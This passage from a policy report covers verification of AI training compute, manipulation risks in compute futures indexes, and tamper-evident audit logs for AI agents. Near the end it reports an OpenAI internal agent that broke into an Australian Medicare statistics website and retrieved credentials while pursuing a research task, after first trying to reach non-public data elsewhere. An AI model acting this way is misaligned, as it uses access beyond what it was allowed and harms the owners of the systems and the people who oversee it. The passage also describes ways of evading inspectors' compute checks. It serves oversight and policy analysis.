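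The fastest developers also helped to shape the counting rules. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues say their analysis matches much of that guidance, and they belonged to the expert group that advised the Commission. The early guidance gave regulators a workable method, but the Commission departed from its experts' advice in places. It was stricter than they were on synthetic data, for example, but more lenient on checking. The experts wanted every developer to report both a count from the model and a count from the hardware, while the Commission lets each developer choose between them.

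A cloud provider that rents chips to the developer could check part of the count without seeing the model. Its bill would show that Marlow used 20,000 chips for 13 days, or 6.24 million chip-hours. At full speed, those chips could have performed at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilisation in language model training is usually between 20% and 60%, which would put the run between 4.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.35 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could use the bill to catch a developer that left out half its chips, but not to determine whether Marlow had passed the threshold.

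The bill also doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions, though some cloud providers could tell from the pattern of activity. If Marlow rented half its chips from each of two companies, neither would see the whole run. Cloud providers could also be required to identify their largest customers, as banks are. Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the power to require this, and expect providers to resist if it threatens their customers' confidentiality.

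A cloud provider isn't always independent of the developer. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that rent from them. Smaller developers are more likely to rent from a company with no stake in the result, but they are less likely to be near the threshold.

### Outside estimators

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group works out training compute for its public database. If the developer has published the number of parameters and tokens, Epoch prefers to calculate compute from those figures because this avoids guessing the hardware's utilisation. Otherwise it calculates compute from the hardware, usually assuming 30% to 50% utilisation.

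OpenAI, for example, had disclosed that training one of its image models took about 2,500 chip-days. Epoch looked up the chip's peak speed, 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and assumed 30% utilisation. Multiplying these figures by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch also had to guess the number precision from the date and the type of company.

When a developer publishes almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate its training compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch fits a curve to the scores of models whose training compute is known, then uses it to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's score. This method overestimates compute when a developer trains unusually efficiently. That error could be useful to a regulator, because a model that performs far better than its reported compute would predict suggests that either the report is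 false or the threshold has missed a capable model.

Epoch gives each entry one of three confidence levels. These are 90% ranges, so about one true value in ten should fall outside them.

| Epoch's label | Range | What an estimate of 10²⁵ would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

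Even the narrowest of these ranges is too wide to show whether Marlow passed the EU threshold. The widest also includes California's threshold. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning compute separately, so its main figure for Marlow would be 9 × 10²⁴ even with perfect information. Anyone who compares the database with a legal threshold has to add the fine-tuning compute to the main figure.

Outside estimates are most useful for finding large discrepancies. If Marlow reported 10²⁴ FLOP and Epoch's best estimate was 3 × 10²⁵, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the logs. But the estimates get worse when developers publish less. In 2025 Erben and colleagues noted that, of several companies with new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training.

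### The regulator

A regulator can demand information that outside estimators have to guess. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers must also keep technical documents that describe the compute and energy they used, and hand them over on request.

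It is most useful to ask for both counts. Suppose Marlow reports 9 × 10²⁴ from the model and 1.01 × 10²⁵ from the hardware. If an official asked about the 12% difference, Marlow would explain that its chips had repeated some calculations, and its engineers could show this in the logs. If the hardware count were 2 × 10²⁵, repeated calculations probably couldn't explain the gap, and Marlow might have run something it hadn't reported.

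Erben and colleagues would settle the legal question with the geometric mean of the two counts, which is the square root of their product. For Marlow that is 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. It would be better to find out why the counts differ. Averaging is reasonable for two noisy estimates, but here it would include half the effect of repeated calculations that the guidelines exclude.

Comparing counts works only for runs that developers report. To find unreported runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners, look for models that perform better than expected from their reported compute, and give employees a safe way to report violations. Employee reports would probably be the most effective, since hundreds of people may know about a large training run.

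The Commission's counting rules also need a firmer legal basis. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested a formal standard for general-purpose models. Until a standard exists, a developer that loses a dispute over 5% of its compute has a good reason to go to court.

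The Commission could make that argument less important by requiring a detailed count from every developer above, say, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would then see all the borderline cases, and it can already designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so Marlow would gain much less by choosing the lower of two utilisation figures.

### Inspectors from a rival state

A regulator can fine a developer that lies to it, but if the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, neither could fine the other. Each would suspect the other's government of helping its companies cheat, and would worry that inspectors might steal its own models.

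*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, inspectors have to confirm that a model came from the training run its owner describes and has the properties the agreement requires. To rule out undeclared uses, they have to account for all the other work in known data centres and make sure nobody has built a hidden one.

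The paper proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. A cheat would have to simultaneously defeat every kind in use.

#### How a check would work

Cankaya describes one possible system in more detail in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in it.

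Suppose American inspectors are checking a Chinese data centre. They install devices called network taps on the cables between the servers. As data passes, each tap calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal its contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the data centre keeps the full records on site.

Later, the inspectors pick some records at random. The data centre must load each one into a sealed set of computers on the site, where its hash must match the one the inspectors already hold. These computers repeat the recorded calculation and report only what both sides agreed in advance to disclose, such as whether the result matches the declared training run. Because the inspectors choose the records after they have the hashes, the data centre can't prepare honest records only for the parts they will examine.

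Random checks can catch a cheating government without repeating much of the work, because inspectors need to find only one false record. If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance drops to 26%, and they would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

People also have to inspect the site to check that the taps are on the right cables and that nobody has added new cables. They would also watch who enters and which machines they touch. Cankaya assumes that neither side will trust chips or software made by the other, so several simple devices from different suppliers would calculate each hash and compare results.

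Cankaya argues that even an accurate total FLOP count wouldn't be enough to stop secret development, because it doesn't show which model a data centre trained or what people used it for. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would need less evidence, but inspectors would still have to know which calculations belonged to which run.

#### What nobody has shown yet

Inspectors would need to know how much work a data centre could have done, which depends on the utilisation its chips can reach. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 chips like Marlow's runs at 45% utilisation, but its owner declares 40% and uses the difference for secret work. Over a year, the hidden 5 percentage points would amount to about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for three training runs at the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best possible utilisation, and the power it should draw, among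 the unsolved problems.

An honest rerun of a calculation may also not match the original exactly, because chips round numbers and adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. Inspectors have to allow some difference, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance. Baker and colleagues also want tests that detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun while concealing what the full run did.

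Even a clear mismatch doesn't prove cheating, because a faulty chip or a bug in the checking software could cause one. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would deter nobody. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a definite explanation, but nobody has yet written such a procedure for AI.

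None of this would find a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. To find one, states would depend on intelligence agencies, satellite images and people willing to talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the easiest to start with because they need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues also expect the technical methods to remain possible to evade until there is substantial progress on the open problems.

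Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two projects already under way in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo itself is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, so its findings are more credible than a demonstration by a company hoping to sell the equipment.

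A rack usually holds a few dozen of these chips, while Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. Cankaya would like a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors and can be installed within weeks or months. A pilot on one rack can show whether the taps miss data and how often honest reruns fail to match. Learning whether inspectors could catch a determined government would require testing the whole system in a large working data centre while a team inside tried to hide a training run.

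## Who sets the price of compute

Marlow's smaller training run took 6.24 million chip-hours, no matter how its engineers counted the FLOP. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the bill would be $15.6 million. No public body sets that rate, and most buyers and sellers keep their agreed rates secret. Several exchanges nevertheless want to sell futures on chip time, and a few young companies are competing to publish the index used to settle those contracts.

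### How chip time is sold

A customer who rents chips on demand pays a posted hourly rate and can leave at any time. Spot capacity is usually cheaper, because the provider can take the chips back. A reservation fixes the price for longer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes price indexes for terms from one month to five years. (GPUs are the chips most AI systems run on.) The largest customers negotiate their own prices and conditions privately.

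The sellers fall into two groups. Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that specialise in renting out AI chips. An anonymous online guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, put the hourly price of renting an Nvidia H100 in mid-2026 at about $2.60 from neoclouds and $7.40 from hyperscalers. The hyperscaler price is closer to an opening offer than to what large customers pay.

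In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures exchanges, gave the preliminary view that private agreements account for most of the compute market's value. An index of on-demand prices therefore covers the most visible part of the market, and may be a poor guide to what the fastest developers pay.

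### From prices to an index

Posted rates are the easiest prices to collect. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft that the company's oversight function had not yet approved, explains how to turn them into an index. Every hour, a computer collects on-demand H100 prices from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, converts them to dollars per chip-hour and removes duplicates. It then drops any provider whose average price differs by more than 33% from its last accepted price or by more than 60% from the median provider's. If at least five providers remain, the index is the average of their quotes. Otherwise, the company republishes the previous figure.

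A provider can post many quotes, so the draft caps each provider's weight at 25%. Suppose one provider posts 50 of 100 quotes, another posts 20, and the rest share 30. The cap halves the largest provider's weight and spreads the other 25 percentage points over the other providers' quotes in proportion. That raises the second provider from 20% to 30%, above the cap, and the draft has no second check to bring it back down.

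Completed trades are better evidence because somebody paid the price. The start-up Ornn uses live-traded spot prices, according to Mondo Visione's *ICE And Ornn To Launch GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). But the average is unreliable on days with few trades, and spot trades leave out long private deals. Surveys can cover those deals. SemiAnalysis polls neoclouds and buyers, then checks their answers against transactions, including some it helps to arrange. This gives it unusually good information but also a business interest in the market it measures.

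The choice of method can change the price a lot. In late May, according to the same anonymous guide, Ornn's H100 index jumped to about $3.20 an hour and then fell to $2.63, while a rival index from Silicon Data rose gradually to $2.64. The comparison came from Silicon Data's head of research, who had an interest in making Ornn's index look erratic. A trader with 10,000 contracts of 730 hours each would have received about $4 million more at Ornn's peak price than at Silicon Data's $2.64.

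### How a compute future pays out

If a futures contract settles in cash, neither side delivers any chips. The buyer receives money if the index ends above the agreed price and pays if it ends below.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) gives these terms for the contracts it planned to launch in October:

| Term | CME's contracts |
|---|---|
| Indexes | Silicon Data's rental indexes for Nvidia's H100 and the newer B200, with a separate contract for each |
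| Size | 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month |
| Smallest price change | $0.01 per chip-hour, worth $7.30 per contract |
| Months available | 36 in a row |
| Last trading day | Last business day of the contract month |
| Settlement | Cash |

Suppose Marlow plans to rent H100s for 6.24 million chip-hours next March. It buys 8,548 March contracts at $2.50, which cover almost exactly that many hours. If Marlow's rent matches the index, its total cost stays the same whatever happens to prices:

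| Final index | Rent | Gain or loss on futures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $12.48 million | $3.12 million loss | $15.6 million |
| $2.50 | $15.6 million | None | $15.6 million |
| $3.00 | $18.72 million | $3.12 million gain | $15.6 million |

At CME's listed rates for non-members, buying these contracts on its electronic platform and settling them would cost about $59,000 in fees, or 0.4% of the rent. A neocloud could sell futures to protect its income, and its lenders, if rents fell.

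The protection fails if Marlow's rent doesn't follow the index. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* explains that its contracts track on-demand prices at neoclouds and leave out hyperscalers. If Marlow rents privately from a hyperscaler at a fixed $2.50 and the index falls to $2.00, Marlow loses $3.12 million on the futures and saves nothing on rent, so its total cost rises to $18.72 million. Traders call this basis risk, and it could make the contracts least useful to the largest buyers of compute.

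### Who stands behind each index

CME chose Silicon Data, a young company with close ties to DRW, a Chicago trading firm. Kutler (2026) describes these ties in *Can’t Get Enough ‘Compute’?*. DRW has invested in Silicon Data and backed Compute Exchange, a marketplace for chip time. DRW's founder, Don Wilson, cofounded Compute Exchange with the investor Suna Said and Carmen Li, who is chief executive of both Compute Exchange and Silicon Data. Silicon Data's indexes use prices from Compute Exchange and many neoclouds. CME's venture fund also invested in Silicon Data, as part of a $30.5 million funding round announced on the day CME set its launch date.

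A firm like DRW could therefore profit from trading the futures while holding stakes in the company that publishes the settlement price and in a marketplace that supplies some of the data. The arrangement has a practical advantage, because someone had to pay for a marketplace and years of price records before an exchange could list futures. Wilson told the CFTC's advisory committee that the indexes are "not readily susceptible to manipulation" and don't depend on a handful of hyperscalers. Broad data would help, but the public would need to know how much of the index comes from Compute Exchange on a typical day and on a settlement day.

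The competitors have conflicts of their own:

| Price source | Where contracts trade or would trade | What goes into the price | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | CME | Neocloud prices and data from Compute Exchange | DRW and CME's venture fund are investors |
| Ornn | Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), Architect and Polymarket US | Spot trades | Also runs a marketplace for chip time |
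| NATIVX | ICE | Prices for compute and network connections, adjusted for energy use | Also runs a compute exchange |
| Compute Desk | Works with Architect | Still building its indexes | Also building trading and delivery technology |
| Kalshi | Kalshi | Its customers' bets on future prices | Runs the market where they bet |

Architect bought a company that already had a federal licence to run an exchange. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* (2026) reported that Architect's arrangement with Compute Desk would let traders exchange a futures position for chip time. If that works, it would discourage manipulation, because anyone who pushed the futures price far above the market price of chip time would attract sellers who could deliver it. Srinivasan reported that Compute Desk's $45 million will partly fund the technology for physical delivery.

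Kalshi and Polymarket US run prediction markets, where customers bet on yes-or-no questions. Kalshi combines bets on different dates into a forward curve, a set of expected prices for the coming months. Breen reports in *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards* that Polymarket US filed a contract on whether Ornn's H100 index will be at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027.

The winning index could be hard to replace. Asymmetrix's *CME and Silicon Data partner to launch first compute futures* (2026) argues that traders become dependent on an index once futures settle against it, much as adopters of a safety standard can become locked in. Lock-in is likely because traders want the contract that others already trade. CME's contracts would also run for up to three years, so any change to the index would alter the value of contracts people already held.

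### A profitable nudge

Suppose posted rates make up 30% of an index, completed trades make up the rest, and one provider supplies 40% of the posted rates. These shares are invented. If the provider raises its rates by 10%, the index rises by

0.30 × 0.40 × 10% = 1.2%.

At an index price of $2.50, that is 3 cents an hour. If the provider has bought 10,000 contracts of 730 hours each, it makes $0.03 × 730 × 10,000 = $219,000.

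A provider that raises its posted rate normally loses customers, but not when all its chips are in use, because it has nothing left to rent. Asymmetrix reported in May that cloud providers had almost no free clusters. Manipulating posted rates costs very little in a shortage like that. A provider that had sold futures could instead profit by advertising a low rate for chips that nobody could rent.

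The filters in CF Benchmarks' draft would catch many mistakes, but a provider could still manipulate the index by raising its price in steps. Suppose every provider charges $2.50, and the one with 30% of the weight raises its price by 26% in each of two consecutive hours, to about $3.97. Each increase is below the 33% limit, and the final price is within 60% of the median. The index rises by 17.6%, which would be worth about $3.2 million on the same 10,000 contracts. Anyone looking at the quotes could see the manipulation, but the contracts might have settled by then.

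An index based on completed trades can also be manipulated. Suppose it gives equal weight to 100 trades a day, and a provider arranges ten of them with a friendly customer at 12% above the market price. The index again rises by 1.2%. If each trade is for one chip for one day, the customer overpays by $72, which the provider can quietly refund. Weighting trades by size would help, because the two would then have to trade a tenth of the day's volume to move the index as much.

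How CME calculates the final settlement price matters as much as the inputs, but its notice omits the method. A provider that manipulated the index for one day would earn the full $219,000 if the final price were that day's index value, but about $10,400 if it were the average of 21 daily values. To earn the rest under averaging, the provider would have to keep its rates high all month.

Yes-or-no contracts are even more sensitive when the price is near the threshold. If Ornn's index stood at $2.48 on 15 March, pushing it up 1.2% to $2.51 would turn a losing "yes" into a winning one. A trader with a million of these contracts, each paying $1, would make up to $1 million from a 3-cent change.

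### What the regulator asked

American law lets an exchange list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a new contract or certify for itself that the contract meets the rules. Under the CFTC's guidance, a cash-settled contract needs a reliable, timely and public price from a liquid market that is hard to manipulate.

On 19 August the CFTC asked the public whether compute has any such price. It proposed no rules, but its preliminary view is that compute may not yet be standardised or liquid enough to support futures like those on other commodities. It says prices are set mainly in private deals and vary dramatically by provider, region and contract. It is also concerned that dominant companies may have enough power over prices to manipulate them or get special terms.

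The CFTC asks several questions about the weaknesses of an index, including what share of transactions have public prices and whether anyone has audited the data. It also asks whether exchanges should be allowed to trade a contract that settles on data the agency can't observe or verify. A regulator has the same problem with a developer's own compute count, but an error in the index immediately moves money from one trader to another.

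The CFTC also asks how to treat an index when the parties best able to move it also supply the chips or the prices. It says they might do so by changing posted rates, sending capacity to or away from a marketplace whose trades count toward the index, or making or refusing trades while the index is being calculated. It also asks whether a futures market would itself change how providers post rates and structure private deals. A provider with a large futures position would have a new reason to care about its advertised price.

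An H100 chip that sits idle today can't provide an extra hour tomorrow, so nobody can build up a stock of chip-hours to sell when the price spikes. The agency points to electricity, which people also have to use as it is produced. Electricity has still had futures markets for decades, but it is far more uniform than compute, and American sellers of wholesale power have to report their transactions to a federal regulator every quarter. A compliance executive quoted by Kutler points out that nobody has to report compute deals.

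### The missed October launch

CME Group (2026) announced on 11 August that trading in its compute futures would begin on 5 October, if regulators allowed it. The CFTC opened its 60-day comment period eight days later. At the advisory committee's meeting on 20 August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that Kalshi had won instant approval for a compute contract while CME had to wait (O'Boyle, 2026, *CFTC Chair Selig Seems Ignorant About Contracts Agency Regulates*). Bautzer (2026) covered the charge in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*.

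Duffy said exchanges had self-certified 2,500 contracts since January 2025 without the agency opposing any. That may overstate the agency's passivity, since Breen reports that in July it suspended a round-the-clock oil contract that CME had certified. But Duffy was right that the two kinds of compute contract raise the same question, because a bet on whether an index will reach $2.50 depends on the same hidden market as a future on that index. The bet is also easier to manipulate when the index is near $2.50. The agency could respond by reviewing Kalshi's contracts as carefully as CME's.

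The agency also had only one commissioner to settle the matter in August, its chairman, Michael Selig, when it would normally have five from both parties. Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing Compute Derivatives* (2026) quotes Selig as saying that America can't win the AI race without a strong market in compute futures, but his agency's document is considerably more cautious.

CME missed its launch date, and the comment period closed on 20 October. A policy group connected with Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency trading platform, urged the CFTC to allow perpetual futures, which have no end date, through its existing case-by-case reviews. The group also wanted standards for settlement prices and market surveillance (Srinivasan, 2026, *Hyperliquid urges CFTC to expedite AI compute futures and perpetuals*). The CFTC had received more than 100 responses by 29 October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC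 weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

By early December there was no public sign that the CFTC had approved CME's contracts or had proposed rules for compute futures. So private companies still decide how to calculate the price, and the agency has yet to decide which of their prices are good enough.

### What went wrong with LIBOR

Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, link compute indexes to past trouble with interest rates. The best-known case is LIBOR, a set of interest rates that once determined payments on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks estimated the rates they would pay to borrow from one another. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

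The banks whose estimates set LIBOR also traded contracts that depended on it. On a $10 billion contract covering three months' interest, moving LIBOR by a hundredth of a percentage point was worth $250,000. Traders asked the colleagues who submitted estimates to raise or lower them slightly. Excluding the highest and lowest estimates made this harder but didn't prevent it, because moving an estimate from the bottom of the list to the top brings a previously excluded high estimate into the average. During the 2008 financial crisis, some banks also submitted low estimates to look healthier than they were.

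The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran LIBOR and had little reason to confront its member banks. In 2012 American and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million, and fines for other banks followed. Britain brought LIBOR under its financial regulator in 2013, and a subsidiary of ICE took over running it the next year. Supervision improved, but banks were making too few of the loans LIBOR was meant to measure, so regulators eventually replaced it. The main American successor, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans, which typically total more than $1 trillion a day.

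Posted chip rental prices are better than LIBOR estimates when customers can rent at those prices, but much more like them when the chips are sold out. The end of LIBOR shows that good supervision can't make up for a lack of trades, so even a scrupulous publisher may be unable to produce a reliable price for long private deals.

### Overseeing an index publisher

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial regulators, wrote principles for oil price publishers in 2012. Expana (2026), which publishes commodity prices, says the principles cover governance, controls, data integrity and conflicts of interest, and that regulators encourage publishers to apply them to other commodities too. Under the principles, a publisher should explain its method, give priority to completed trades, record how it used its judgement, and keep those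 records for years. An outside auditor should check every year whether the publisher follows its own rules.

Publishers can adopt the principles voluntarily, as Fastmarkets (2025) did for metals and forest products. They then normally choose and pay the auditor, an arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A European Union law that took effect in 2018 goes further, requiring publishers to manage conflicts of interest, follow a published method and ensure their benchmarks reflect the market they claim to measure. Fastmarkets set up a Finnish subsidiary to run benchmarks under the law, and Finland's financial regulator authorised the subsidiary. The draft from London-based CF Benchmarks refers to Britain's version of the law and provides for a yearly review and a consultation with users before any material change.

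The United States has no general equivalent. The CFTC supervises the exchange and can punish manipulation, but a company doesn't need a licence to publish an index. Proper oversight of Silicon Data would require someone outside the company to see every provider's share of the index, the buyers and sellers behind Compute Exchange's data, and DRW's futures positions together. CME can see positions in its own contracts, but a manipulator could hold the rest of its position on another exchange.

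The CFTC asks whether an exchange should have to share information with every marketplace and provider whose prices enter its index. This would be among the most useful rules the agency could adopt, but it would be intrusive, and some providers might stop supplying prices, leaving the index with fewer sources. The agency could reduce that problem by requiring large providers to report their deals confidentially, as electricity sellers report theirs. An index publisher could then receive averages that include private contracts without learning what any one customer paid.

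### What earlier listing would have gained and risked

Wilson argued in August that delaying the futures was a mistake, because companies that can manage the risk of price changes can borrow more cheaply. This is plausible. Suppose a neocloud owes $1 billion on its chips, and selling futures would persuade its lenders to cut the interest rate by half a percentage point. It would save $5 million a year, so a three-month delay would cost it $1.25 million. The White House also hopes that a better financial market will help start-ups and academics get access to large amounts of compute.

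Delay also doesn't stop the trading. Spheron, a cloud vendor, reports that Architect already offers perpetual compute futures based on Ornn's data on its Bermuda exchange. Another start-up, Liquid Compute, says it is arranging private contracts while its American licence applications are pending. A listed contract would give the CFTC a market it could watch, and real trading might be a better test of the indexes than comment letters.

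But basis risk would reduce the savings for companies with private contracts, and a scandal could close the market. Congress banned onion futures in 1958 after two traders cornered the Chicago onion market, and the ban is still in force.

The comment period alone would have delayed CME's launch by only about two weeks. That delay is worth accepting to find faults before three years of contracts depend on the index. An indefinite wait is harder to defend, because much of the evidence the agency wants will come only from a working market.

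Kutler reports that Tushar Jain, an investor on the advisory committee, suggested a compromise of testing new designs on a small scale first. The CFTC could let CME start if CME settled contracts on a monthly average, gave the agency the raw prices, and limited each trader to 1,000 contracts. The nudge in the example would then earn at most $21,900, even if the provider kept its rates high all month. Marlow could protect only about 12% of its smaller training run within that limit, so the agency would have to raise the limit, or exempt companies that actually rent compute, for the market to be much use to large developers.

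## Who keeps the audit trail

An index publisher that follows IOSCO's principles keeps its records for years, so an auditor can later find out how it arrived at a price. No comparable rule yet applies to most AI systems. Developers and their customers decide what to record and when to delete it, and an investigator has to work with whatever they kept.

### What an entry holds

Suppose Marlow sells an AI agent to a furniture retailer, which uses it to pay invoices. A useful entry for one payment might look like this:

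| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2027, 14:03:22 UTC |
| System version | Marlow agent 4.2, with the retailer's instructions of 1 March |
| Input | Invoice 8841 for £4,200, and the matching order |
| Action | Told the bank to pay £4,200 into the supplier's account |
| Authority | The finance manager's standing approval of payments up to £5,000 |
| Result | The bank made the payment |

If the account turns out to belong to a thief, investigators can use the input to tell whether the thief forged the invoice or the agent misread a genuine one. Marlow can use the version to rerun the same agent on the same invoice. The authority field shows whether the agent exceeded its limit or the manager had set the limit too high.

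The agent shouldn't write its own log entries, because it could skip some or get them wrong. Marlow could put a program called a gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway would record each instruction before passing it on, then add the result when the bank replies. If the system crashes between those two steps, the log will still show an attempt with no result.

The gateway then sends the entry to storage that the agent can't reach, where programs can add entries but not change them. The retailer's fraud team may need to read everything, while Marlow's engineers may need only the version and the error message. The log should also record who reads it.

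Invoices contain names and bank details, which privacy law generally forbids a company to keep longer than it needs them. The retailer could encrypt each entry's details with a separate key and destroy the key when that period ends, which would make every copy unreadable, including backups. If somebody sues before then, the retailer has to postpone deleting anything relevant.

### How to expose a changed entry

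A log's keeper can use hashes to prove that it hasn't changed old entries. Hashes are the fingerprints that inspectors' network taps would calculate in a data centre. In a hash chain, the keeper calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

A toy version needs only arithmetic. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the payment, and keep the last three digits:

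| Payment | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the second payment to 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 420 | 420 |
| 75 | 015 | 025 |
| 310 | 415 | 485 |
| 60 | 965 | 455 |

Changing one old payment changes every later fingerprint. This toy version is easy to cheat, since a forger who also lowered the third payment from 310 to 240 would restore the original fingerprints, 415 and then 965. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody is known to have found two inputs with the same fingerprint.

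To check one entry against the end of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate everything after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The keeper calculates a fingerprint for each entry, then one for each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, called the root. In a log of eight entries, the keeper can prove that entry 3 is included by supplying three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them with entry 3 and checks that the result matches the root.

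Doubling the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

None of this helps if the keeper holds the only copy of the root, because it can change an entry and recalculate everything. If the retailer sent its latest root to an outsider every hour, it would have at most an hour to alter an entry without anyone being able to tell. It could still keep two versions of the log and send different roots to different people, so the recipients have to compare what they received.

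The fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when the keeper wrote it, or that the log is complete. If the gateway records 990 of 1,000 payments, the tree built from those 990 will pass every check. The retailer's auditor could find the missing ten on the bank's statement, because the bank kept its own record and had no reason to leave them out.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked it to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The internal agent lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. There is no evidence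 that it reached individual medical records. *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?* (Jha, 2026) notes that the website was separate from the systems that handle those records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of what followed from documents released in parliament:

| Date, Australian time | What happened | Days after the breach |
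|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff there see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the security flaw, and the national cyber intelligence agency hears of it | 88 |
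| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

OpenAI had the evidence in the agent's records from the start, but found it only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face break-in. A website's log usually records the requests that reached it, but not the agent's task or why it picked that site. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

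Because OpenAI held the record, the government also had to rely on its summary. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, meaning passwords or access keys. An agency that believed this had less reason to change its passwords. Eighteen days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), a fuller account that listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. OpenAI had probably learned more in between. Kwon defended the delay by saying the company had wanted to understand the facts first, but after four weeks it still had an important one wrong.

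A law requiring developers to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, to about 15 August. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. Somebody has to read the logs as they come in to shorten that period, and there is a lot to read. By October OpenAI was using about 7,000 chips to search some 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents.

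Australia also added to the delay. OpenAI sent its email to a poorly chosen address, but the email then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator. A reporting law therefore has to name an office that will read the report and pass it on.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It asked the government to consider compulsory reporting with a deadline. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and went further, promising a duty to report serious incidents quickly and a safety regulator that can impose large fines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI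 and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards added that his company would have given notice within days, which Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, took as a dig at OpenAI.

### Five possible keepers

The review also observed that developers have the best view of how their models behave. That is a good reason for a developer to keep detailed records, but others could keep them too:

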